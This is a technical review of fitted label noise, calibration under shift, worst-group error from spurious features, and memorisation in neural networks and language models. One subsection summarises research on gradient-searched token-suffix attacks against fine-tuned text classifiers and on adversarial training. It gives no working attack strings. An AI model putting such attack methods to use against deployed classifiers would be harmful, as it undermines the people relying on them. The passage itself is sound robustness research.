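A temperature chosen on familiar data can leave a classifier miscalibrated when the inputs change, and fitted noise is one reason. Suppose a classifier has normally distributed scores in each class, 90 per cent accuracy and perfect calibration after temperature scaling. New inputs then vary more in the tail directions that store the fitted noise, which doubles the variance of the scores without changing their average in each class. Accuracy falls to about 82 per cent, but average confidence stays at about 90 per cent because the extra variation makes many scores larger in absolute value. Predictions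 made with 90 per cent confidence are right only 75 per cent of the time.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it shrinks the weights that fit noise and the weights that fit signal by the same factor. A ridge penalty or early stopping can reduce the noise weights by more than the signal weights, so the same shift would add less variance to the scores. Temperature scaling also leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so it does not protect against adversarial attacks that change the predicted class.

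Experiments confirm that temperature scaling works less well under distribution shift, although they do not isolate the role of label noise. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on slightly distorted images. ECE rose significantly as the distortion increased, but remained lower than without temperature scaling. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several independently trained networks, worked better under strong distortion, and five networks provided most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under moderate or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come only from having more parameters.

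Minderer and colleagues found that as image distortion increased, calibration deteriorated more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than in older designs, with or without temperature scaling. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but usually better calibrated on strongly distorted ones. The model families that were best calibrated on ordinary images also tended to be best calibrated on several collections of naturally different images, such as drawings.

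Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes, such as a new hospital scanner. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from different places. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both before and after the shift. Recent methods designed for shifts did not necessarily improve much on simpler corrections.

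For a single model, the most effective step was to add a small number of images unrelated to the task, such as pictures of textures, to the data used to fit the correction. This worked with every correction tested. For ensembles, it was better to leave out the unrelated images and correct each model before averaging.

Improvements under shift often made calibration worse on familiar data. The example with normally distributed scores suggests why. After the shift, the classifier would need an additional temperature of 2 to be calibrated. The same temperature would make it underconfident on the original inputs, where predictions made with 75 per cent confidence would be right 90 per cent of the time. No single temperature suits both sets of inputs, so someone who expects a shift has to decide how much calibration on familiar data to give up.

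## Errors on small subgroups

A model can have a low average error and still be wrong about most members of a small group. This often happens when a spurious feature predicts the label for most of the training data but points to the wrong label for the rest.

### Larger models and the worst group

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on two image datasets with this problem. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people are men. Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a group, and the smallest group in each dataset makes up about 1 per cent of the data.

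The researchers weighted the examples so that every group counted equally in training, then varied the size of the models:

| Dataset | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models that fit every label |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew. The large models classified every blond man and every waterbird on land correctly in training, but did worst on new examples from those groups. Without the weights on training examples, worst-group error was high at every size. Increasing model size therefore raised worst-group error by cancelling the benefit of these weights.

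In simulations, larger models had a higher worst-group error only if one group was much bigger than the other and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the core feature, which depends on the true label. With groups of equal size, larger models had the lowest worst-group error.

### Why memorising the exceptions takes less norm

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result with a linear model. To illustrate, suppose 1,000 correctly labeled training examples fall into two classes, coded 1 and −1. The core feature equals the class plus noise of variance 1. The spurious feature equals the class in 950 ordinary examples and its opposite in 50 exceptions. Ten million irrelevant features have a total variance of 1, so the irrelevant parts of different examples have length close to 1 and are almost at right angles to each other.

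Gradient descent on the log loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. If the core and spurious features leave an example's score short of 1 by e, a component of the weights along the example's irrelevant part can make up the difference, which adds e² to the squared norm of the weights.

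A classifier that uses only the spurious feature can give it a weight of 1. The ordinary examples then need no correction and each exception is short by 2, so the squared norm is 1 + 50 × 4, or 201. A classifier that uses only the core feature leaves about two-thirds of all examples short because that feature is noisy, so its squared norm is at least about 460. The shortest vector has a squared norm of about 138. Its weight is 0.83 on the spurious feature and only 0.46 on the core feature, so it usually misclassifies new exceptions.

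| Classifier | Average error | Error on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible average error | 4.0% | 68% |
| Maximum margin, fits every label | 4.2% | 79% |
| Core feature only | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Even the classifier with the lowest possible average error gets 68 per cent of the exceptions wrong, because they are too rare to affect the average much. Imbalance causes most of the harm in this example, and interpolation adds 11 percentage points. Without the irrelevant features, reweighting the groups to count equally would solve the problem, because the spurious feature would then carry no information about the label and logistic regression would use only the core feature. But reweighting does not change the maximum-margin classifier.

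Sagawa and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds if exceptions are fewer than about 1 in 2,000 examples, the spurious feature is precise enough, and there are enough irrelevant features. In a comparable case without irrelevant features, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one-quarter.

One possible remedy, based on the norm argument, is to discard most of the ordinary examples. If 50 of each kind remain, the spurious feature predicts the label correctly only half the time, so using it no longer reduces the number of examples to memorise. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4 per cent of the training data, with equal numbers from each group. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent. The best small model trained on all the data had a worst-group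 error of 25.6 per cent and an average error of 11.3 per cent.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, find that memorisation can be harmful even when the core feature determines the label perfectly. In their example, the model learns the spurious feature first because it has a larger scale and agrees with the label in 90 per cent of cases. Errors on the exceptions then force the model to learn the core feature, unless the inputs also contain irrelevant features. In that case the model memorises the exceptions, the training loss goes to zero, and no training signal is left to make it learn the core feature.

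How often this happens depends on how distinctive the individual examples are. Suppose the core feature is always 1 or −1 and the spurious feature is five times as large. By the norm argument, relying on the spurious feature and memorising 100 exceptions requires a smaller weight norm than using the core feature only if the irrelevant part of each input has a squared length above about 420.

Bayat and colleagues propose a training method that increases an example's influence on the loss when networks that did not train on that example predict its label incorrectly. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2 to 90.5 per cent on CelebA and from 72.6 to 88.1 per cent on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by 3 and 7 percentage points respectively. The method stops training when worst-group accuracy on validation data is highest, so these results do not require the model to fit every label.

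### Why reweighting stops working

Under the log loss, an example's influence on the weights falls as e^(−s), where s is its score, so multiplying its loss by 256 has the same effect as lowering s by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters early in training, when scores are small. Once the model fits every label, the scores keep growing, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this in deep networks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weights had no visible effect on the share of images the networks classified as dogs. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78 per cent of models that differed only in their random seed.

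A penalty on squared weights restored some of the effect, probably because it keeps the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments with consistent results.

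The effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the models trained with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 epochs to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Reweighting may therefore still work when training stops early.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of importance weighting to the loss function rather than to interpolation. They replace the exponential tail of the log loss with a polynomial one, such as 1/s, where s is an example's score. The example's influence then falls as 1/s², so multiplying its loss by 256 has the same effect on its influence as dividing its score by 16. Because the weight changes the score by a constant factor, it still matters when scores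 are large.

The weights on the smaller class also have to be larger than usual. In very high dimensions, where training inputs are nearly at right angles, a linear classifier is approximately a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) and by a positive number. That number also determines the example's margin. In the maximum-margin classifier, these multipliers are about equal, so a class with ten times as many examples has ten times the influence. With the loss 1/s, the multipliers are proportional to the cube root of the weights, so balancing the classes requires a weight of 1,000 on each example in the smaller class instead of the usual 10.

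Wang, Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with such weights, test error on balanced data goes to zero in a problem where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 12.5 per cent or more. They also trained networks past the point where they fitted every label, using a dataset with ten times as many cats as dogs and a small sample of CelebA. With weights, the new loss consistently gave higher test accuracy than the log loss, by as much as 9 per cent. Early stopping improved the results with both losses, but the models then no longer fitted every label.

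### A loss that balances the groups

*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) proves that an interpolating classifier can also do well on the worst group when there is a spurious feature. The paper uses the vector-scaling loss, which is computed after multiplying each example's score by a factor proportional to its group's share of the training data.

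If there are 950 ordinary examples and 50 exceptions, the factors are 0.95 and 0.05. Training equalizes the scaled scores, so the exceptions' margins, and therefore their multipliers, become 19 times as large as those of the ordinary examples. The two groups then have equal influence, since 950 × 1 = 50 × 19. The spurious feature agrees with the label in one group and disagrees in the other, so its contributions cancel, while the core feature's contributions add up.

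In the theorem, worst-group error goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, even if the imbalance also grows. The theorem assumes that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one, that there are far more dimensions than the square of the number of examples, and that the learner knows the group of every training example. An alternative loss that only adds a constant to each score can fail in the same setting, because the constant, like a weight, becomes negligible as the scores grow.

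### When interpolation rules out equal treatment

The theorem of Wald and colleagues seems to contradict this result, since it applies to every learning rule that separates the training classes with a positive margin. In their data model, each input is the sum of a core signal, a spurious signal and random noise. Both signals change sign with the label. The spurious signal is multiplied by a number θ between −1 and 1 that depends on the environment, such as the hospital that supplied the data. The training data come from two environments, with θ = 1 in the first. The robust error is the classifier's highest error over all values of θ.

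The argument is easiest to follow if θ is 0 in the second environment, so that its examples contain no spurious signal. Let B₁ and B₂ be the sums of the multipliers in the two environments, scaled so that the squares of all the multipliers add up to 1. Then

```
reliance on spurious signal       B₁        (length of spurious signal)²
---------------------------  =  -------  ×  ----------------------------
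 reliance on core signal        B₁ + B₂       (length of core signal)²
```

Fitting every example with margin γ requires every multiplier to be at least about γ, so B₁ is at least N₁γ, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples in the two environments. The scaling limits B₂ to at most √N₂. With 800 and 100 examples and a margin of 1/120, B₁ is at least 6.7 and B₂ at most 10, so the first fraction is at least 0.4. If the squared length of the spurious signal is at least 2.5 times that of the core signal, the classifier relies on the spurious signal at least as much. At θ = −1 the spurious signal then cancels or outweighs the core signal, and the error is at least 50 per cent. (These numbers ignore the theorem's constants.)

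Wald and colleagues' remedy splits the training data in half. It trains one classifier for each environment on the first half, then uses the second half to find the best combination of the two classifiers that gives positive examples the same average score in both environments. If θ were 0.5 in the second environment, the method would subtract half of the first classifier from the second. The spurious signals would cancel, since 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and half of the core signal would remain. This subtraction gives negative multipliers to the examples used to train the first classifier, which an interpolating classifier cannot have.

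In simulations, five existing methods for removing spurious features had lower robust error than ordinary training when the data had few dimensions. This advantage disappeared as the number of dimensions grew and the methods began to fit every label. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues also tested a fairness penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed positives across backgrounds. The penalty stopped working for an ordinary classifier with 1,000 or more features, which fitted every label. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by an average of 20 per cent at every model size.

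### Assumptions that let both theorems hold

Behnia and colleagues' theorem requires the core signal to be at least as strong as the spurious one, while Wald and colleagues prove theirs for a problem in which the spurious signal is stronger.

The small group also provides different information in Behnia and colleagues' model, where the spurious feature points the wrong way in that group (θ = −1). Giving the group more influence can therefore cancel the feature. If θ is 0 in the small group, as in the example above, there is nothing to cancel it with. The robust error also covers environments absent from training, whereas Behnia and colleagues test only on groups the learner has seen.

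Wald and colleagues' theorem can also apply at θ = −1, but only to classifiers with a margin above about 17√N₂/N₁. The vector-scaling loss gives the larger group a margin of only about √N₂/N₁, so the theorem does not apply. An interpolating classifier can therefore treat groups equally if the training data contain labelled groups in which the spurious feature reverses and the core signal is strong enough. If the feature is only weaker in the second group, or the test environment is new, it may be necessary to leave some training examples unfitted.

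### When memorising rare examples helps

The strongest argument for memorisation comes from subgroups too small for a model to learn in any other way. A singleton is an example that is the only one from its subgroup. Feldman calculates that each singleton left unfitted raises the expected error by the average share of the population that such a subgroup makes up.

If there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common, about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons, the only examples from their subgroups. Each singleton left unfitted adds about 0.47/50,000 to the error, and a model that fits them poorly has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible. All the extra error falls on rare subgroups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*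 (2025) builds on Feldman's argument and suggests that memorisation can also help models handle new combinations of rare features.

Feldman assumes that a prediction for one member of a subgroup carries over to the others, as it does in the nearest-neighbour rule. In Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, it does not carry over, because the classifier memorises each exception through irrelevant features that new exceptions do not share. So memorisation can help rare groups in Feldman's theory but not in the linear model.

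It also exposes a tension with benign overfitting. Fitted noise is harmless on average when the correction for one example barely affects predictions for others, but a correctly labelled rare example is useful only if its correction does affect them. A model that keeps all its corrections separate is therefore protected from wrong labels but learns nothing from singletons.

### Correcting a model after training

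Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, argue that large models often learn the features needed to classify rare groups well but combine them badly in the last layer. They propose two corrections to apply after ordinary training. One retrains only the last layer, for instance on data with fewer examples from the dominant groups. The other sets a separate classification threshold for each value of the spurious feature.

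In the paper's experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds, the corrections were competitive with changing the training. With a correction, using a larger model could reduce worst-group error, though the abstract limits this conclusion to "certain settings". The threshold method also requires knowing the spurious feature's value for each new input.

The worked example suggests why a threshold can be enough. The maximum-margin classifier adds 0.83 to the score or subtracts it, depending on the spurious feature. A threshold of 0.83 or −0.83 cancels this shift, so predictions depend only on the core feature and the error is 15.9 per cent in both groups. The corrected classifier still fits every training label, because each training example had a score of at least 1 in favour of its label and a shift of 0.83 is too small to reverse that. In this example, a classifier can therefore interpolate the training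 data and have equal error in both groups, although ordinary training does not produce one that does.

Larger models may also be the better choice when the groups are unknown. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language models of many sizes without reweighting. Increasing model size did not worsen worst-group performance and sometimes improved it. The improvement was consistent for pretrained models on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' results, since training without reweighting leaves no correction for a larger model to undo.

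### Separating wrong labels from imbalance

Sagawa and colleagues and Wald and colleagues prove their theorems for data with no wrong labels, so imbalance and a spurious feature are enough to produce high worst-group error in an interpolating model. Label noise can make that error worse. If 10 per cent of the training labels in the worked example are flipped at random, the maximum-margin classifier's average error, measured against the correct labels, rises only from 4.2 to about 5.0 per cent, but its error on exceptions rises from 79 to almost 100 per cent.

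This happens because only examples that need a correction influence the weights. With clean labels, about 250 ordinary examples and the 50 exceptions need one, so exceptions make up a sixth of the examples that influence the weights. The flipped labels reduce the weights on both main features. Nearly every example then needs a correction, and the exceptions' share falls to a twentieth. The core feature therefore receives much less weight relative to the spurious one.

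Balancing the groups can prevent this damage even if the classifier fits every flipped label. In the example with flipped labels, suitable thresholds again reduce the error to 15.9 per cent in both groups. Behnia and colleagues prove a more general result for training labels that are each flipped with a small enough probability ξ. Under their assumptions, the worst-group error of a classifier trained with the vector-scaling loss, measured on equally noisy labels, approaches ξ, the lowest possible value. Overfitting is then benign for the worst group as well as on average.

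When a model can learn a subgroup only from that subgroup's own examples, wrong labels do more harm the fewer examples there are. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, a model that copies the label of a subgroup's only example (a singleton) is wrong about the whole subgroup in 10 per cent of cases. A majority vote is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases with three examples and 0.1 per cent with nine. Feldman's theorem accounts for this by multiplying the benefit of fitting a singleton by the difference in probability between its recorded label and the most likely alternative. With two classes, 10 per cent of labels flipped and no other information about the label, that difference is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. In a large subgroup, memorising a mislabelled example is unnecessary and can be harmful, because the other examples reveal the correct label.

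Label noise also makes it harder to find the groups that need help. In the worked example with flipped labels, the spurious feature disagrees with the recorded label in about 140 training examples. Of these, 95 are mislabelled ordinary examples and only 45 are correctly labelled exceptions. A method that gives more influence to examples other models get wrong, such as Bayat and colleagues', could therefore reinforce mostly wrong labels.

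The image experiments cannot fully separate the two causes because real groups may also differ in how noisy their labels are, as Sagawa and colleagues point out. A tester could separate them by correcting the labels in one copy of the training data, equalising the group sizes in another, and comparing how much each change reduces worst-group error.

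## How far the results apply to large neural networks

Most theorems about benign overfitting assume that the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples and that the model fits every noisy label. In the linear theory, the weights that store the noise are also largely separate from those that carry the signal. Large neural networks often violate at least one of these assumptions, and few experiments on them distinguish the effect of fitting noise from those of model size or long training.

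### Many parameters but few input dimensions

Unlike a linear model, a network can have billions of parameters even when its inputs are small. ImageNet, for instance, has about 1.3 million training photographs, but networks usually receive each one as only about 150,000 numbers, so the inputs have fewer dimensions than there are training examples. In Mallinar and colleagues' covariate-shift experiments, extra parameters did not make up for such a shortage of dimensions.

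When the number of input dimensions stays fixed as the data grow, overfitting is often tempered, meaning that the error settles above the lowest possible level. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, calculate this gap, the excess risk, for kernel interpolators. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as i^(−α), with α above 1, the excess risk approaches (α − 1)σ², where σ² is the noise variance. For the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a ReLU network on d-dimensional data, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess risk approaches σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance when d is 10. They also trained ResNets on two-class image problems with some labels flipped. When the networks fitted every label, each additional percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of test error. Networks that stopped training early came close to zero test error as the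 training set grew. The data sets were of moderate size, and the paper does not establish whether the results hold at larger scales.

Tempered overfitting raises ordinary test error, so part of the damage is visible and already gives a reason to stop training early. Hidden costs are a bigger concern for networks whose test error barely changes as they fit the noise.

### Wrong answers in small transformers

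In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add pairs of four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training problems, 5 per cent had wrong answers. By about step 4,000, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to reproduce the wrong answers. By the end, it had memorised almost all of them and still solved new problems almost perfectly.

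The network stored the wrong answers differently from the way the linear theory describes. It worked towards the correct answer first, then replaced it with the memorised one. Du and colleagues read out the leading digit of the answer from the network's intermediate layers. For mislabelled problems, layer 2 gave the correct digit about 50 per cent of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10 per cent. Layer 3 gave the correct digit about 0 per cent of the time and the memorised one about 100 per cent.

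In a second task, the model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Erasing the mentor's identity from the network's internal state also made it worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, even though a look-up table would not need the mentor. Memorised noise therefore relied on the same computation as correct answers. In a linear model, one can remove the tail weights and leave the head intact, but such a clean separation may not be possible in these networks. Du and colleagues measured accuracy only on familiar kinds of problem, so their results do not show whether the memorised answers had hidden costs.

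### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of which they see about once. Developers then fine-tune them on much smaller data sets, often going through the data several times.

Language models have far too little capacity to interpolate their pretraining data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.64 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in small transformers trained on random labels. One of the larger models that Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Even at 3.64 bits per parameter, it could store only 0.15 bits per token. Another, with 14 billion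 parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, could store only 0.003 bits per token. To reproduce every token, a model would have to store the information that the preceding text doesn't determine, which is typically more than one bit per token. It can still memorise some passages, especially repeated ones.

In fine-tuning, by contrast, a model can have far more capacity than it needs to memorize the labels. A set of 20,000 yes-or-no labels contains at most 20,000 bits, and a model with 7.6 million parameters could store about 6 million bits even at the lower estimate. Whether it fits all the labels depends on how long it trains and how many of its weights can change.

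### Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), to classify texts. They trained each model for three passes over 20,000 examples. The main attack added ten tokens to the end of a text, using the model's gradients to search for the most damaging ones. The attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after the attack.

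Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. For film reviews, the attack's median success rate fell from almost 100 per cent against the smallest model to below 20 per cent against the largest. For spam detection, it was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Test accuracy would have been a poor guide to the spam results, since even the smallest Pythia model was at least 98 per cent accurate before the attack.

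Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. They were also more robust when the attacker placed the tokens slightly before the end of the text, though no model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

Larger size helps more consistently against changes that are not optimised to fool the model. In *FLUKE* (2025), misspellings in school mathematics problems produced an "unrobustness" score of 10 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 2 per cent for models with 70 and 405 billion. Negation remained difficult, with scores of 22, 17 and 18 per cent for the same three models. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split the text of mathematics problems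 into unusual tokens. This reduced performance by 21 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters and 16 per cent for one with 14 billion, although the two did about equally well on normally split text.

None of these studies varied the label noise, so they can't show whether fitting wrong labels makes a language model easier to attack. They are still useful evidence about model size.

### Fine-tuning on wrong labels

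Wrong labels in fine-tuning data sometimes reduce accuracy very little. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels in a set of positive and negative reviews:

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

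Llama-2 did better with 30 per cent of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. GPT-2 lost only 0.6 points with 20 per cent flipped, perhaps because it did not fit the flipped labels. A network that fitted all of them would lose roughly 20 points if it followed the ResNet pattern. The study measured accuracy and changes inside the networks, but not calibration or performance under adversarial perturbation or distribution shift.

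Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured confidence as well. They fine-tuned a model with about 395 million parameters to choose between options, such as which department should handle a message. It made four passes over 2,818 examples, and they tested it on 1,065 others with uncorrupted labels. Each noisy row below comes from a single run:

| Training labels | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
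|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10% replaced at random | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20% replaced at random | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40% replaced at random | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| 20% replaced by the most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

Much of this apparent conflict with the fitted-noise view arises because the test labels did not contain the training noise. With 20 per cent random noise, the model's average confidence was about 71 per cent. If the test labels had contained the same noise, its accuracy would have been about 68 per cent, making it slightly overconfident. The model had learned roughly how often the recorded labels were correct, and its own answers were correct more often than that.

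The experiment also can't show how fitting wrong labels affects a model's confidence. Four training passes may have been too few for the model to fit them. The training software then rescaled the model's confidence using a held-back sample with the same share of wrong labels, which would have lowered its confidence even if it had fitted the wrong labels.

Khan and Misri did test much longer training, but only with the original labels. On 143 examples, training for 54 passes instead of 4 raised accuracy from 74.3 to 76.2 per cent, a difference that could be chance, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.7 to 20.6 per cent. On 564 examples, 20 passes raised the ECE from 5.3 to 13.1 per cent. Long training can therefore cause severe miscalibration without added label noise.

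### Accuracy after a shift

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, compared two versions of one model at nearly equal test accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and saved it after 3 and after 10 passes:

| Measure | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
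| The same problems with a neutral sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less familiar sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| ECE | 14.5% | 20.4% |

Ordinary accuracy rose slightly, but the other three measures got worse. The drop in accuracy after the shift was uneven. About half of it came from one set of science questions, where accuracy fell from 17.9 to 12.0 per cent, while the longer-trained model did better on another set. Averaging the weights of the two versions gave higher accuracy than either one, on both the familiar problems and the less familiar sets.

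Ruan and colleagues did not corrupt any answers, so deliberately added label errors cannot explain the difference. But worked solutions are noisy in a broader sense, because a question can have several valid solutions and does not determine which one appears in the training data. The longer-trained model assigned much lower probability to the reference solutions of new problems, which suggests that it placed too much probability on particular ways of solving them. The study can't separate this from other effects of long training, because it did not vary how many valid solutions the model was trained on.

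An image experiment isolates the effect of noisy labels on accuracy after a shift. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained ResNet-50 networks with 0 to 30 per cent of the labels or captions corrupted, then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features for each task. With 5 or 10 per cent noise, average accuracy on 14 ordinary tasks could rise slightly, but accuracy on tasks with a shift, such as from photographs to sketches, fell steadily as noise increased. Someone who tested only on the ordinary tasks could therefore have preferred a network that performed worse after a shift.

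Since only the noise differed, it must have caused the decline. Testing whether the networks had to fit the wrong labels for this to happen would require comparing networks from before and after they fit those labels.

### An experiment to isolate the effect of fitting noise

The studies that come closest each leave out part of the comparison:

| Study | Varied label noise | Compared shorter and longer training | Measured, besides ordinary accuracy |
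|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with wrong labels | None of the four costs |
| Khan and Misri | Yes | Only with clean labels | Calibration |
| Ruan and colleagues | No | Yes | Shift, calibration, reworded prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, in pretraining | No | Shift |
| Howe and colleagues | No | No | Attacks |

The satellite-image experiment described earlier compared networks that fitted noisy labels with networks that did not, but the networks also differed in size and regularisation. None of these studies measures all four costs while varying only the label noise and whether the model fits it.

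A suitable experiment would start with one pretrained model and one fine-tuning set, in two versions with clean and partly wrong labels. The researchers would save the model early and late in training on each version. To choose the early point, they would track the mislabelled examples separately, as Du and colleagues did, and stop while the model still gave the true label for most of them. The late point would come when it reproduced the recorded labels. The clean runs would stop after the same numbers of steps. For each cost, the quantity of interest is then

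```
(late − early, with wrong labels) − (late − early, with clean labels)
```

Subtracting the clean run's drop in accuracy from the noisy run's removes the effect of long training. If accuracy under distribution shift fell by 2 points during the clean run and by 5 during the noisy one, fitting the wrong labels would account for 3 points. If it fell by 2 points in both, that would suggest the costs have other causes.

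All four saved models should have about the same error on ordinary test data with correct labels. This is easier to achieve at a low noise rate. Khan and Misri found no detectable loss of accuracy at 10 per cent noise, although their single run could not rule out a loss of up to 1.7 points. If fitting the noise does raise the test error, the overfitting is not benign in that setting, and part of its cost is visible in the test error. The researchers could then compare the noisy model with clean models trained on few enough examples to have the same test error.

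Each cost must also be measured carefully. Attacks should use the same search effort against every model. The shifted data should include inputs that vary in directions where the training data barely varied, since the linear theory predicts the most damage there. For calibration, the researchers should report results before and after temperature scaling, and fit the temperature on correctly labelled data. Every subgroup should have the same share of wrong labels, so that the effect of noise isn't mistaken for the effect of group size. Repeating the experiment with real annotators' mistakes would show whether random label flips exaggerate the harm, as they did for image networks under attack.

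The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between random seeds. In Khan and Misri's study, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.7 points with half the training data and 1.6 points with a fifth of it, though each figure comes from only two seeds. If the four models in the formula varied independently by these amounts, an experiment would need about 4 seeds per condition with half the data, and 20 with a fifth, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point effect.
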